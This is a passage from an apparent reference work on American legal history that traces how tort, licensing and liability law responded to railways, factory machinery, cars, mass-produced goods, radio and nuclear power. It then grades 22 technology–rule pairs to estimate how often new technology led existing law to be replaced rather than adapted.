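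## When did a technology bring a new legal regime?

Courts and legislatures kept most of the old rules for copying machines, the internet and police surveillance, at least in part. Railways, factory machinery, cars, mass-produced goods, radio and nuclear power each brought a new set of rules or came close to it. Because all six fit that description, they can't be used to estimate how often a technology brings new rules.

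Five of the six concern accidents. These fall under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the harm. Tort law has two main standards. Under strict liability, whoever causes an injury pays for it, even if they were careful. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care.

### Railways and the rise of negligence

Before about 1820, Americans worked mostly with hand tools and animals, and they rarely sued each other over accidents. *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford 2018) gives several reasons. The person who caused an injury was often a relative or friend with little money, and nobody could buy liability insurance. Courts barred anyone with an interest in a case from testifying, so an injured man could not describe his own accident. Lawyers could not lawfully work for a share of the winnings. They also had to choose between one form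 of action for direct injuries and another for indirect ones, and a wrong choice lost the case. In an 1803 English case, a man broke his collarbone jumping from his carriage after another driver ran into it, and the two sides argued over whether the injury was direct.

Gifford thinks that courts applied something close to strict liability to the few claims that reached them. Then railways made serious accidents common. By the 1890s they were killing about 6,000 Americans a year and injuring 40,000. Railway companies also had far more money than a careless neighbour. From 1848 states began to let witnesses with a stake in the case testify, and courts gradually accepted lawyers who worked for a share of the award.

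Meanwhile, the courts changed the standard for accident liability. In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts held that an accident victim had to prove that the defendant had not taken ordinary care. By about 1870 negligence had become the general American rule without any legislature enacting it.

Historians disagree about why judges changed legal doctrine in favour of railways and other new industries. Morton Horwitz argued in 1977 that judges were subsidising these industries at the expense of the people the industries injured. An open subsidy would have meant taxes and a political fight, whereas a change in doctrine attracted little notice. Lawrence Friedman's milder view is that judges shared the general enthusiasm for railways and did not conspire with anyone.

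Gary Schwartz tested this account by reading every nineteenth-century tort opinion from the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California. He later read those of three more states up to 1860. As Rabin (2002) recounts in *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, Schwartz found little support for an earlier rule of strict liability and many cases in which courts made careless companies pay. Injured workers were the main exception. Gifford objects that Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, where much of the industry was. Rabin thinks Schwartz's reading of his cases was mostly correct.

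John Fabian Witt offers a different explanation, based on the liberal idea that the state should restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm. A judge who believed this would see little reason to make someone pay for an accident he could not have avoided. Gifford answers that this liberalism was itself partly a product of the Industrial Revolution. That may be so, but by that reasoning almost any idea of the period would count as an effect of technology. *Brown v. Kendall* is also awkward for Gifford because it involved no machine. The defendant was using a stick to break up a fight between his dog and another man's when he hit the man in the eye.

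Open Casebook's *Notes* on the case favour another criticism of Horwitz, that so few injured people sued before 1850 that judges had little liability to cut back. On this view, Shaw's ruling looks more like the start of modern accident law than a retreat from more generous rules. Gifford's account of how rarely people sued supports this. In *Contingency, Immanence, and Inevitability in the Law of Accidents*, Witt (2007) distinguishes three kinds of history: those that find an inner logic in accident law, those that stress chance, and those that treat the outcome as inevitable. Gifford's is closest to the third kind, but the evidence from the early nineteenth century is probably too thin to show that the outcome was inevitable.

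This pair only just meets the inclusion test. In 1853 the Tennessee Supreme Court said liability rules had to be reasonable so that they wouldn't deter people from investing time and money in railways. The grade is 4 (Replaced) because a careful person was no longer liable for directly injuring someone, and a 4 doesn't require a statute. If Schwartz is right that courts had been looking for fault all along, they only refined the rule and the grade should be 1. Railways would then not count as a structural rewrite under either definition.

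### Factory machinery and workers' compensation

Negligence was hardest on people injured at work. Nicholas Farwell, a railway engine driver, lost a hand when his train derailed because another employee had left a switch in the wrong position. In *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842), Shaw held that an employer was not liable to one worker for another's carelessness. He reasoned that a worker was as likely as his employer to know about such dangers and could guard against them just as well. That might have been true in a small workshop, but an engine driver could not supervise a switchman miles up the line.

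This was the fellow-servant rule, one of three defences available to employers. Under assumption of risk, a worker who knew about a danger and stayed in the job was treated as having accepted it. Under contributory negligence, a worker whose own carelessness had played any part in the accident recovered nothing. The economic historian Fishback reports that in samples of fatal accidents, only about half the families received any payment, and those that did received about a year's income on average.

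By 1900 the rules were also becoming a problem for employers, because legislatures and courts had begun to remove the defences. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that, outside the railways, seven states had laws limiting the defences in 1900 and 23 had them by 1911. Over the same period, the number of non-railway workplace accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 a year to 490. In 1902 a Washington State court ruled that an employer who had illegally left a machine unguarded could not argue that the worker had accepted the risk. By 1910 liability insurance for a new Washington factory with every safety device cost $1.50 per $100 of payroll, up from 45 cents.

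The unions at first wanted to abolish the defences and keep the right to sue. But many injured workers still received nothing under the new liability laws, and much of what employers spent on insurance went to insurers and lawyers. In 1909 the American Federation of Labor endorsed workers' compensation, under which employers pay fixed benefits for any injury at work, regardless of fault. The National Association of Manufacturers did the same two years later.

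Employers and workers needed legislation to make this bargain. Courts refused to enforce a contract in which a worker gave up the right to sue before any accident had happened, and 28 states had written that rule into statute.

Under the new laws, an injured worker typically received medical care and up to two-thirds of his wages, often subject to a weekly limit. In return he gave up the right to sue for negligence, including a jury trial and any damages for pain and suffering. Payments to accident victims rose by 75 to 200 percent as a share of payroll, according to the Independent Institute's review of Fishback and Kantor's book. The 3 to 15 percent of victims who would have won large awards in court were worse off.

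Workers also paid for some of this through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor found that non-union coal miners' wages fell enough to offset the entire increase in expected benefits, while union miners' wages fell much less. They argue that even the non-union workers were probably better off, because few had been able to buy decent accident insurance on their own.

New York passed a compulsory workers' compensation law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down the next year for taking employers' property without due process. New York had to amend its constitution before passing a new law in 1913, whereas Sousa's opponents and the aviation lawyers had been wrong to predict that Congress would need an amendment. Most other states avoided the problem by letting employers opt out and be sued for negligence instead, though employers who did so lost all three defences. Forty-three states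 adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921, and Mississippi became the last state to do so in 1948.

Factory machinery and employers' liability is a clear 4, because pay for most injured workers stopped depending on fault. The early workers' compensation laws left out farm workers and domestic servants, and railway workers still sue for negligence under a 1908 federal act, which abolished the fellow-servant rule for them.

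### Cars and no-fault insurance

Cars caused a similar problem. About 33,000 Americans died in car accidents in 1930, nearly as many as in 2010, when there were far more cars. A railway or factory could usually pay for the injuries it caused, but most drivers could not, and in 1929 only 27 percent of registered cars had liability insurance. A committee of judges, lawyers and law professors, working through Columbia University, found that 79 percent of permanently disabled victims hit by uninsured drivers received nothing, compared with 4 percent of those hit by insured drivers.

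In 1932 the committee proposed copying workers' compensation. Under this Columbia Plan, victims would have received limited benefits from an administrative body without having to prove fault. The proposal easily meets the inclusion test. No state adopted it, but by 1935 at least some drivers in 29 jurisdictions had to buy insurance or prove that they could pay a claim. Today 49 states require drivers to carry liability insurance.

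The law professors Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell revived the idea in 1965 in a weaker form. Each driver's own insurer would pay for medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, regardless of who caused the accident. Only people with serious injuries could sue for pain and suffering. Massachusetts enacted the first such law in 1970, and by 1976 more than two dozen states had some form of no-fault insurance, though a few of them did not restrict lawsuits. No state has adopted no-fault since 1976, and several have repealed it. *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* (Engstrom, 2012) notes that in a decade people went from calling no-fault "inevitable" to discussing its demise.

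Supporters of no-fault insurance had promised lower premiums. The research organisation RAND found that injury costs were 12 percent higher under no-fault than under ordinary liability insurance in 1987, and 73 percent higher in 2004 (reported in Insurance Journal, 2010). The main reason was medical spending. In some states an injured person could sue only once his medical bills passed a set amount, which gave him a reason to run them up. Gifford points out that, for the extra money, no-fault insurance paid a larger share of victims and paid them sooner.

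Voters noticed the premiums, however. In Colorado, insurers' average injury payments rose by almost half in three years, to $306 per insured vehicle in 2002. The state let its no-fault law expire in 2003, and by 2004 costs had fallen back to their earlier level, according to Claims Journal's *Study* (2008). Michigan had promised unlimited medical benefits. By 2019 its premiums were the highest in the country, and the legislature cut the scheme back, according to Born and Klein's *No-Fault Auto Insurance Reform in Michigan* (2025).

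In the states that kept the fault rule, insurers had largely stopped applying it to small claims. In a study of insurance adjusters published in 1970, the sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that, to settle quickly, they looked at whether a driver had broken a traffic law and seldom considered whether a jury would find him careless. Nearly everyone who could show a financial loss received something. Adjusters and lawyers commonly calculated the total by multiplying the medical bills, often by three.

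Some law firms now handle such claims in bulk. Engstrom (2011) calls these firms "settlement mills" in *Sunlight and Settlement Mills*, and argues that they quietly achieve many of the aims of no-fault. They take on clients with little screening and may settle weak claims together with strong ones. Insurers offer something for almost every claim. No American state has enacted a pure no-fault system for cars, but a settlement mill client with a minor injury may have much the same experience as they would under one.

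The no-fault schemes have become more like litigation. In *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort*, Engstrom (2015) writes that claims keep moving from the schemes to the courts, and that the schemes themselves have become slower and more combative. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* found that no-fault and fault states had grown more alike in their litigation patterns and their payments for pain and suffering.

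Cars and the fault rule get a 2 (Amended) because most states added a duty to insure and left negligence in place. Michigan alone would get a 3, and giving the whole country that grade would make cars a structural rewrite on the broad definition. The grade is based on statutes and court rulings, so it misses much of what happened. For small claims, practice moved most of the way towards the Columbia Plan without any change in the formal rule.

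### Mass-produced goods

In the nineteenth century, a customer whose chair collapsed could sue the carpenter who had made it and sold it to him, but someone who bought a factory-made chair from a shop usually could not sue the factory. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected a mail-coach driver's claim against the man who supplied the coach because the two had no contract. American courts adopted this requirement of a contract, known as privity, with an exception for inherently dangerous products such as poisons.

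Few people challenged the privity rule. Rabin points out that nineteenth-century saws and ladders were almost certainly at least as prone to defects as modern ones, yet lawsuits over them were scarce. He suspects that victims and their lawyers knew the rule would defeat their claims, so they didn't sue. A shortage of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that an old rule works well for a new technology.

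New York's highest court effectively ended the requirement in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the users of any product that will foreseeably endanger them if it is carelessly made. Precedents from the age of the stagecoach, he wrote, "do not fit the conditions of travel today". Other states gradually followed, and the change meets the inclusion test.

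An injured customer still had to prove that the manufacturer had been negligent, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the factory. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that the company should be liable even without proof of negligence. He reasoned that mass production had left customers unable to check products themselves, and that a manufacturer could insure against injuries and spread the cost over its prices. No other justice joined his opinion, but the court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and nearly every state had done the same by the mid-1980s.

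The early cases mostly concerned manufacturing defects, where an item comes out differently from its design, such as a bottle with a flaw in the glass. Strict liability suits these well, though Schwartz argued that it changed few results because a manufacturing defect usually means somebody was careless. Most later lawsuits were about the design or a missing warning. To decide whether a design was defective, courts began to compare the cost of a safer one with the injuries it would have prevented, which is much the same as asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. For warnings, most courts hold a manufacturer responsible only for risks it knew about or should have known about.

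From the mid-1980s, state legislatures also limited what injured people could recover. Gifford concludes that the product liability revolution was mostly false. That is fair for designs and warnings, but not for *MacPherson*, because the right to sue a distant manufacturer has survived everywhere.

Mass-produced goods and the privity rule are graded 1, Reinterpreted. Courts extended the duty of care to users as well as buyers, much as *Katz* widened the meaning of a search. The privity requirement disappeared, which is an argument for a 4, but the grade is lower because the people the old rule protected kept their protection. The rise of negligence, by contrast, took away a ground for suing.

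### Radio

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 mainly with ships in mind, a few months after the *Titanic* sank. Anyone who wanted to transmit needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Commercial broadcasting began in 1920, and by the middle of the decade several hundred stations were competing for a small number of frequencies. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, tried to keep their signals apart but had very little power to do so. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he could choose an applicant's wavelength but couldn't refuse a licence.

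The Zenith Radio Corporation then challenged Hoover's remaining power. Hoover had given its Chicago station two hours a week on a shared frequency. Zenith moved to another that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926 a federal judge ruled for Zenith, holding that the 1912 act gave Hoover no authority to impose such limits. In July the Justice Department agreed, and Hoover stopped trying to impose them. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months. Many stations changed frequency or raised their power, and in some cities listeners heard little but interference.

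The *Chicago Tribune*, which owned the radio station WGN, asked a local court to stop a smaller station from drowning out its broadcasts. The smaller station, run by the Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station company, had moved close to WGN's frequency. In November 1926 Judge Francis Wilson granted a temporary order against it. No statute gave WGN a right to its frequency, so he reasoned by analogy. The law protected a business's trade name against imitators, and in the western states the first person to use water from a stream had a better claim than those who came later. Similarly, he reasoned, WGN had built up an audience at its own expense and had used the frequency first.

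Congress acted before other courts could decide whether to follow him. In December 1926 President Calvin Coolidge told Congress that the department's authority under the 1912 law had broken down and that broadcasting had drifted into "chaos". Within days, Congress required anyone seeking a licence to give up any claim of ownership in a frequency. The Radio Act, which Coolidge signed on February 23, 1927, made that requirement permanent. It also created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence for up to three years if that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission replaced it in 1934.

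The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the courts would have solved the problem if Congress had left them alone. Property rights in frequencies would have let stations buy and sell them, as people do with land. The Oak Leaves ruling shows that a court could at least begin to recognise such rights. But it was a temporary order from one trial judge in a dispute between neighbours, and stations hundreds of miles apart could interfere with each other at night. Settling the boundaries between all those stations by lawsuit would have taken years.

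Radio and the 1912 licensing law score 4, because Congress repealed the old act and introduced a different principle. The government began choosing between applicants instead of licensing everyone who qualified, so a licence that had become little more than a registration now determined who could broadcast at all. One could argue for a 2, since broadcasters needed a federal licence both before and after the change.

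### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had a special legal regime before it had an industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of nuclear technology. Private companies could not own nuclear fuel or the reactors that produced it, and much of the science was secret by default. This was a more drastic break with ordinary law than anything Congress did for aircraft or radio, but it did not last. By the early 1950s the government wanted a civilian power industry, partly to keep ahead of Britain and the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under a licence from the commission, and from 1964 they could own the fuel as well.

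Few companies were eager to do so, because under accident law a company that caused a nuclear disaster would have owed damages to everyone it harmed, with no upper limit. Insurers, even after pooling their resources, offered only $60 million of cover for each reactor. In March 1957 a study for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large plant might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Such an accident was very unlikely, but reactor manufacturers told Congress that they could not risk their companies by accepting unlimited liability. That complaint meets the inclusion test.

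The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy all the insurance available. The government promised to pay up to $500 million beyond that, and the act capped total liability at $560 million. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up three months later. Congress meant the act to last ten years, until insurers had enough experience to do without it. It has renewed the act ever since, most recently in 2024, with an extension to the end of 2065. The industry now provides the money through insurance and, after a serious accident, a levy on every reactor operator. The liability limit has risen to roughly $16 billion.

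In return for the cap, the law made it easier for victims to claim. Since 1966, a company responsible for a serious release of radiation has had to give up the defence that it took reasonable care. Workers' compensation similarly limits damages and removes arguments about fault, but nuclear claims still go through the courts. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap against a challenge by people living near planned reactors, who argued that it deprived them of full compensation.

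Accident liability for nuclear power gets a 3 (Supplemented), because Congress added a dedicated scheme but state tort law still applies beneath it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), which allowed a jury to award punitive damages against the operator of a plutonium plant under Oklahoma law, even though federal regulators were responsible for the plant's safety. Reactor ownership would have gotten a 4 in 1950, when the usual freedom to build and own a machine no longer applied to reactors, but Congress restored much of that freedom in 1954.

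### Who wanted the change, and how long it took

| Technology and old rule | Who pressed for a change | How long it took | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways and strict liability | Companies defending lawsuits, with sympathetic judges | About 50 years, 1820 to 1870 | 4 |
| Factory machinery and employers' liability | Employers, unions and insurers | 69 years from *Farwell* to the first lasting state laws, then ten years to reach 43 states | 4 |
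| Cars and the fault rule | Law professors and other reformers | 38 years from the Columbia Plan to the first no-fault law | 2 |
| Mass-produced goods and privity | Injured customers and a few judges | 74 years from *Winterbottom* to *MacPherson* | 1 |
| Radio and the 1912 licences | Broadcasters and Hoover | Ten months from the Zenith ruling | 4 |
| Nuclear power and unlimited liability | Reactor makers, power companies and insurers | Three years from the 1954 act | 3 |

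The periods are only roughly comparable, since the start of each problem is debatable. Radio's period is seven years if measured from the first commercial broadcasts. Even so, the two quickest changes were the ones an industry needed before it could operate properly. Broadcasters were losing listeners to interference, and the reactor makers could refuse to build. Both groups dealt with a single legislature, whereas accident law was mainly a matter for the states.

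Injured people had much less influence on timing. Workers had been losing cases under the fellow-servant rule for decades before employers began to lose cases too, and the states legislated soon after workers and employers wanted the same reform. No-fault car insurance never had such agreement. Trial lawyers fought it, insurers were divided, and most drivers cared mainly about their premiums.

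## How often was existing law adapted, and how often replaced?

The cases so far make 22 technology–rule pairs: two for aircraft, six for machines that copy and transmit, five for the internet, three for surveillance and encryption, and six for accidents, radio and nuclear power. All are American. AI is excluded because most of its disputes are still open. The grades and the rates calculated from them are original to this reference, and others could reasonably grade some cases differently.

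### The 22 pairs

In the table, the first dispute is the earliest lawsuit, ruling or complaint in each pair's history. The settlement is the ruling or statute that most influenced the grade. Grades run from 0, where courts applied the old rule unchanged, to 4, where another rule replaced it.

| Technology and old rule | First dispute | Settlement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and landowners' rights | 1919 | 1926 | 2 |
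| Aircraft and control of the airspace | 1922 | 1926 | 3 |
| Player pianos and the right to copy music | 1888 | 1909 | 2 |
| Photocopiers and fair use | 1968 | 1976 | 2 |
| Cable television and the right to perform | About 1960 | 1976 | 2 |
| Video recorders and copyright liability | 1976 | 1984 | 1 |
| Digital audio tape and home copying | 1987 | 1992 | 3 |
| Chip layouts and copyright's exclusion of useful objects | 1979 | 1984 | 3 |
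| Internet: contracts and signatures | 1996 | 2000 | 2 |
| Internet: jurisdiction across borders | 1996 | 1997 | 0 |
| Internet: limits on speech | 1996 | 1997 | 0 |
| Internet: liability for users' posts | 1991 | 1997 | 4 |
| Internet: online copyright | 1996 | 1998 | 3 |
| Wiretaps and unreasonable searches | 1928 | 1968 | 3 |
| Location tracking and unreasonable searches | 1983 | 2018 | 1 |
| Encryption and export controls | 1993 | 2000 | 2 |
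| Railways and strict liability | About 1820 | About 1870 | 4 |
| Factory machinery and employers' liability | 1842 | 1911 | 4 |
| Cars and the fault rule | 1932 | 1970 | 2 |
| Mass-produced goods and privity | 1842 | 1916 | 1 |
| Radio and the 1912 licences | 1923 | 1927 | 4 |
| Nuclear power and unlimited liability | 1954 | 1957 | 3 |

Some of the dates are debatable. The date for cars, 1970, is the year of the first no-fault law, but many states required at least some drivers to have insurance by 1935. The *Chatrie* ruling extended the protection against location tracking in 2026, but the Supreme Court had already changed the old rule by 2018.

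No pair fails the inclusion test, so the count keeps all 22. Three of them pass only narrowly: landowners' rights, online contracts and railways.

### The rates

Four pairs ended in replacement and count as structural rewrites on the strict definition: railways, factory machinery, radio and liability for users' posts. Six more ended with a dedicated statute or agency added to the old rules, which makes ten rewrites on the broad definition. The most common grade was 2, given to seven pairs. Courts left the old rule unchanged in only two pairs.

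Under the strict definition, 4 of the 22 pairs were rewrites, or 18%. With so few cases, it is safer to use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the rate as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of rewrites and *n* the number of pairs. The rule starts from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. It pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, so a small sample without any rewrites doesn't imply that rewrites never happen.

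The same model gives a 95% credible interval for the rate. Given the observed cases, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. If the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies inside the interval.

| Period | Strict definition (grade 4) | Broad definition (grades 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
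| Whole period | 4 of 22: 21% (interval 7% to 39%) | 10 of 22: 46% (27% to 66%) |
| Within ten years of the first dispute | 2 of 22: 13% (3% to 28%) | 7 of 22: 33% (16% to 53%) |

The law absorbed the technology about four times in five on the strict definition and about half the time on the broad one. The intervals are wide, and probably still too narrow, because they rest on the assumptions that the pairs are a fair sample and that their outcomes are independent, neither of which is quite true.

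### How long it took

The ten-year figures are lower because some of the largest changes were slow. Railways, factory machinery and wiretaps count as rewrites under the broad definition, but each took at least 40 years. Only radio and liability for users' posts reached grade 4 within ten years.

The median time from first dispute to settlement was seven years, and the mean was between 18 and 19. Fourteen of the 22 pairs settled within ten years. The other eight took 16 to 74 years, and four of them concern accidents. Half of the 14 quick settlements were rewrites on the broad definition, so a quick settlement wasn't necessarily a minor one.

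Recent disputes have usually settled faster. The median time to settle was 38 years for the nine pairs whose disputes began before 1950, compared with five years for the 13 that began later. Much of that difference arises because the older group includes most of the accident law, which the states changed one at a time. Location tracking, a recent dispute, still took 35 years.

The ten-year rate depends on the chosen starting date. Control of the airspace took four years from the start of Herbert Hoover's lobbying in 1922, but 16 from Simeon Baldwin's article of 1910. Counting from 1910 would make the ten-year rate 29% on the broad definition.

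A settlement date also doesn't show what people do while they wait. Depoorter argues in *Technology and uncertainty* that legal delay and uncertainty lead to more self-help in copyright. The photocopying clearinghouse is arguably an example, since publishers and businesses were trading licences years before a court ruled on copying by companies.

### Making the choices differently

*Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, warns that people who make too many arbitrary choices in defining a base rate can confirm their own biases. Its example is an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The article's reference class was candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", which assumed that he would lose.

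The 22 pairs have a milder version of this problem. The six pairs for accidents, radio and nuclear power are in the sample partly because of how they turned out, and they account for three of the four replacements. Without them, the estimate falls from 21% to 11% (interval 1% to 29%) on the strict definition, and only from 46% to 39% (interval 18% to 62%) on the broad one.

The next table shows the effect of this choice and several others.

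| Change to the count | Strict definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 of 22: 21% | 10 of 22: 46% |
| Leave out the six pairs chosen for their outcomes | 1 of 16: 11% | 6 of 16: 39% |
| Leave out the three pairs that barely pass the inclusion test | 3 of 19: 19% | 9 of 19: 48% |
| Move doubtful grades down one step | 1 of 22: 8% | 8 of 22: 38% |
| Move doubtful grades up one step | 6 of 22: 29% | 15 of 22: 67% |
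| Count each technology once, at its highest grade | 4 of 17: 26% | 9 of 17: 53% |
| Count each technology once, at its lowest grade | 3 of 17: 21% | 7 of 17: 42% |
| Merge the copyright pairs into one, at grade 2 | 4 of 16: 28% | 7 of 16: 44% |

A grade is doubtful here if a different one would also have been reasonable. Lowering the doubtful grades changes railways, radio and users' posts from 4 to 3, and digital audio tape and online copyright from 3 to 2. Raising them changes wiretaps and control of the airspace from 3 to 4, and landowners' rights, cable television, online contracts, encryption and cars from 2 to 3.

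For some pairs, the alternative grade is more than one step away. Railways could drop from 4 to 1, and encryption could rise from 2 to 4. Resolving every doubt fully in favour of absorption would give 8% on the strict definition and 25% on the broad one, while resolving them all fully the other way would give 42% and 71%. Both extremes are unlikely because all the errors would have to be in the same direction.

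Counting each technology once matters mainly for the internet, whose five grades run from 0 to 4.

The seven copyright pairs, which include online copyright, are the clearest case of outcomes that depend on each other. Congress settled the copyright rules for photocopiers and cable television in a single act, and the same committees and industries recur across the pairs. The habit of courts ruling first and legislators responding goes back to *Donaldson v. Beckett*, according to *Happy Birthday Statute of Anne* (2010). In that case, the House of Lords in effect reversed an English judge's ruling from five years earlier on how long copyright lasted.

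Merging the seven pairs raises the strict rate to 28%, because none of them ended in replacement. In the copyright cases, which make up almost a third of the sample, Congress amended old law and hardly ever replaced it, but the accident law cases show a very different pattern.

### Which way the sample leans

The sample has other biases that no recalculation can fully remove. Most of them make rewriting look more common than it was.

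Famous disputes are easier to find than obscure ones, and a dispute often becomes famous because the law changed. When a court applies the old rule, there may be one short opinion and nothing for a historian to write about. Greenberg, a lawyer at the U.S. Copyright Office, lists radio, for example, among the technologies that disrupted copyright, but courts in the 1920s treated broadcasting a song as a public performance under the 1909 act. Most accounts of law and technology skip this and cover the fight over frequencies. The copyright dispute over radio is missing from the table, as is the dispute over police access to encrypted messages, which would score 0.

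Nobody knows how many quiet absorptions are missing. If one were missing for every pair in the table, the rates would be 11% on the strict definition and 24% on the broad one. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the rates, especially the broad one, depend on cases that left few records.

Claims of crisis often came from people who stood to gain from a new law, which raises the replacement rate. Vyas (2025) argues that writers on copyright too readily assume that new technology requires new policy, and overlook the power of those who benefit from the change. Lobbyists also exaggerate, which adds false alarms such as the video recorder. This lowers the rate, but probably by less.

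Technology may not be the main cause of some of these disputes. Yelderman (2023) attributes part of copyright's uncertainty to the judicial process rather than to technical change. The rates measure how often the law changed after people became alarmed about a technology, but they don't show that the technology caused the change.

The sample's American bias probably affects the strict and broad rates differently. Adding the European pairs for online hosts and personal data, which both score 3, would lower the strict rate slightly, to 19%, and raise the broad rate to 50%. Two European cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an American sample overstates replacement and understates new regulation.

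Grading only formal rules clearly makes rewriting look rarer than it was, because it leaves out changes in practice, such as the way American insurers came to settle small car claims.

As estimates for new technology in general, both rates are more likely to be too high than too low. The strict rate is less reliable because it rests on only four cases, three of which were chosen partly for how they turned out.

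### What other people have counted

No published study appears to grade legal outcomes across several fields in this way. *Legal Evolution in Response to Technological Change* draws three general lessons from past disputes: old legal categories may no longer apply, awe at a new technology can distort legal analysis, and nobody can reliably predict what new disputes will be about. The chapter's summary does not report how often any of these things happened.

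The nearest count, *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up* (Rosenblatt, 2026), compares how long copyright law took to settle around a series of disruptive technologies. The time has generally fallen, but never below eight years. A similar survey by Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses photocopying, covers seven technologies since the late nineteenth century and also finds that the process is getting faster but still takes many years. In contrast, three of the copyright pairs in the table settled in five years or less. The definitions probably differ, since a statute can determine a pair's grade long before lawyers agree on what the statute means.

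Political scientists and lawyers have much more data on a related question, how often Congress overrides the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. They counted a statute as an override if it rejected the Court's holding outright, would have changed the result of the case, or would change the result of later cases.

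Half of these overrides came within about four and a half years of the decision. The mean was 11.4 years because a few came extremely late, including one that reversed a ruling from 1806. Overrides meant to rebuke the Court took an average of three and a half years, but most overrides were routine updates with support from both parties, and those took an average of 13 years. The technology disputes were similarly skewed, with many settled quickly and a few lasting decades, although the table measures time from the first dispute rather than from a Supreme Court ruling.

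The total of 275 overridden decisions doesn't show how often Congress overrides the Court unless we also know how many decisions it left alone. For an earlier period, 1946 to 1990, Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford found 197 overrides among 5,484 decisions, or 3.6%, in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*. They followed each decision from the year the Court made it until 1990, about 21 years on average, so the chance of an override in any one year was roughly 0.17%. These figures are probably a little low, because Uribe and colleagues relied on published legislative histories, and Christiansen and Eskridge found many further overrides by also checking how later courts described each case.

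The 3.6% override rate is not directly comparable with the much higher rates for technology. It covers every Supreme Court decision, including thousands that upset nobody with any influence, whereas a technology passes the inclusion test only after somebody has complained about the law. The override rate can be much higher for a narrower set of decisions. Uribe and colleagues cite a 1957 study by the political scientist Robert Dahl of 38 rulings that struck down federal laws within four years of their enactment. Congress responded to 19 of them with override legislation.

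The override figures also miss most of the ways the law adapted to technology. They leave out state legislatures, which created workers' compensation, and statutes that Congress passed before the Supreme Court had ruled, such as those on chips, digital tape and radio. Christiansen and Eskridge also exclude decisions based on the Constitution or the common law, so *Olmstead* would not qualify. Only three of the 22 pairs depended mainly on how the Supreme Court read a federal statute. Congress overrode the Court on two of them, player pianos and cable television, but not on the third, video recorders. That rate is far above 3.6%, but these cases are famous partly because of how Congress responded.

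The old law can survive an override. Congress overrode both the piano roll and cable rulings by adding to the Copyright Act, and both pairs score only 2. Christiansen and Eskridge list *Silkwood*, which allowed punitive damages against a plutonium plant, as a decision that Congress overrode in 1988. The 1988 act restricted punitive damages in nuclear cases, but state accident law still decides much of what victims can claim, so the grade remains 3. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* found that, ten years after an override, courts still widely cited most of the overridden decisions as controlling.

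The Supreme Court seldom reverses itself either. According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings from its founding through the 2024 term, less than 1%, overturned an earlier one. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and *Olmstead* stood for 39. Because the percentage is a share of new rulings, it doesn't measure the chance that a given precedent will be overturned. The 236 also exclude rulings like *Carpenter*, where the Court limited an old doctrine without overturning it.

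The override figures are most useful as evidence about Congress. Overrides peaked between 1991 and 1998, when Congress overrode 86 decisions, and then fell sharply. The law professor Richard Hasen had dated the decline from 1991 and blamed political polarisation. Christiansen and Eskridge objected that the 1990s were both highly polarised and the busiest period for overrides. They put more weight on a shift in Congress's agenda after 2001 towards subjects such as terrorism, taxes and health care, and they expected overrides to recover eventually.

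They also thought *Vance v. Ball State University*, a 2013 ruling on workplace harassment, was a good candidate for an override, and wrote that if Congress did not act within the decade, the decline would look more like a lasting trend. Frost's *Academic highlight* (2014) drew attention to the same case. Congress had not overridden *Vance* by the end of the decade. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (July 2026) quoted a political scientist who thought Congress was unlikely to pass legislation in response to the Court's decisions that term, because the parties were polarised and the majorities small.

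Congress produced most of the outcomes graded 2 or 3 in the table, nearly all of them before 2001. If it now legislates less often in response to the courts, the same kinds of dispute would more often be graded 0 or 1. Christiansen and Eskridge expected federal agencies to update the rules instead. That has become harder since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

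## What decides whether existing law is kept?

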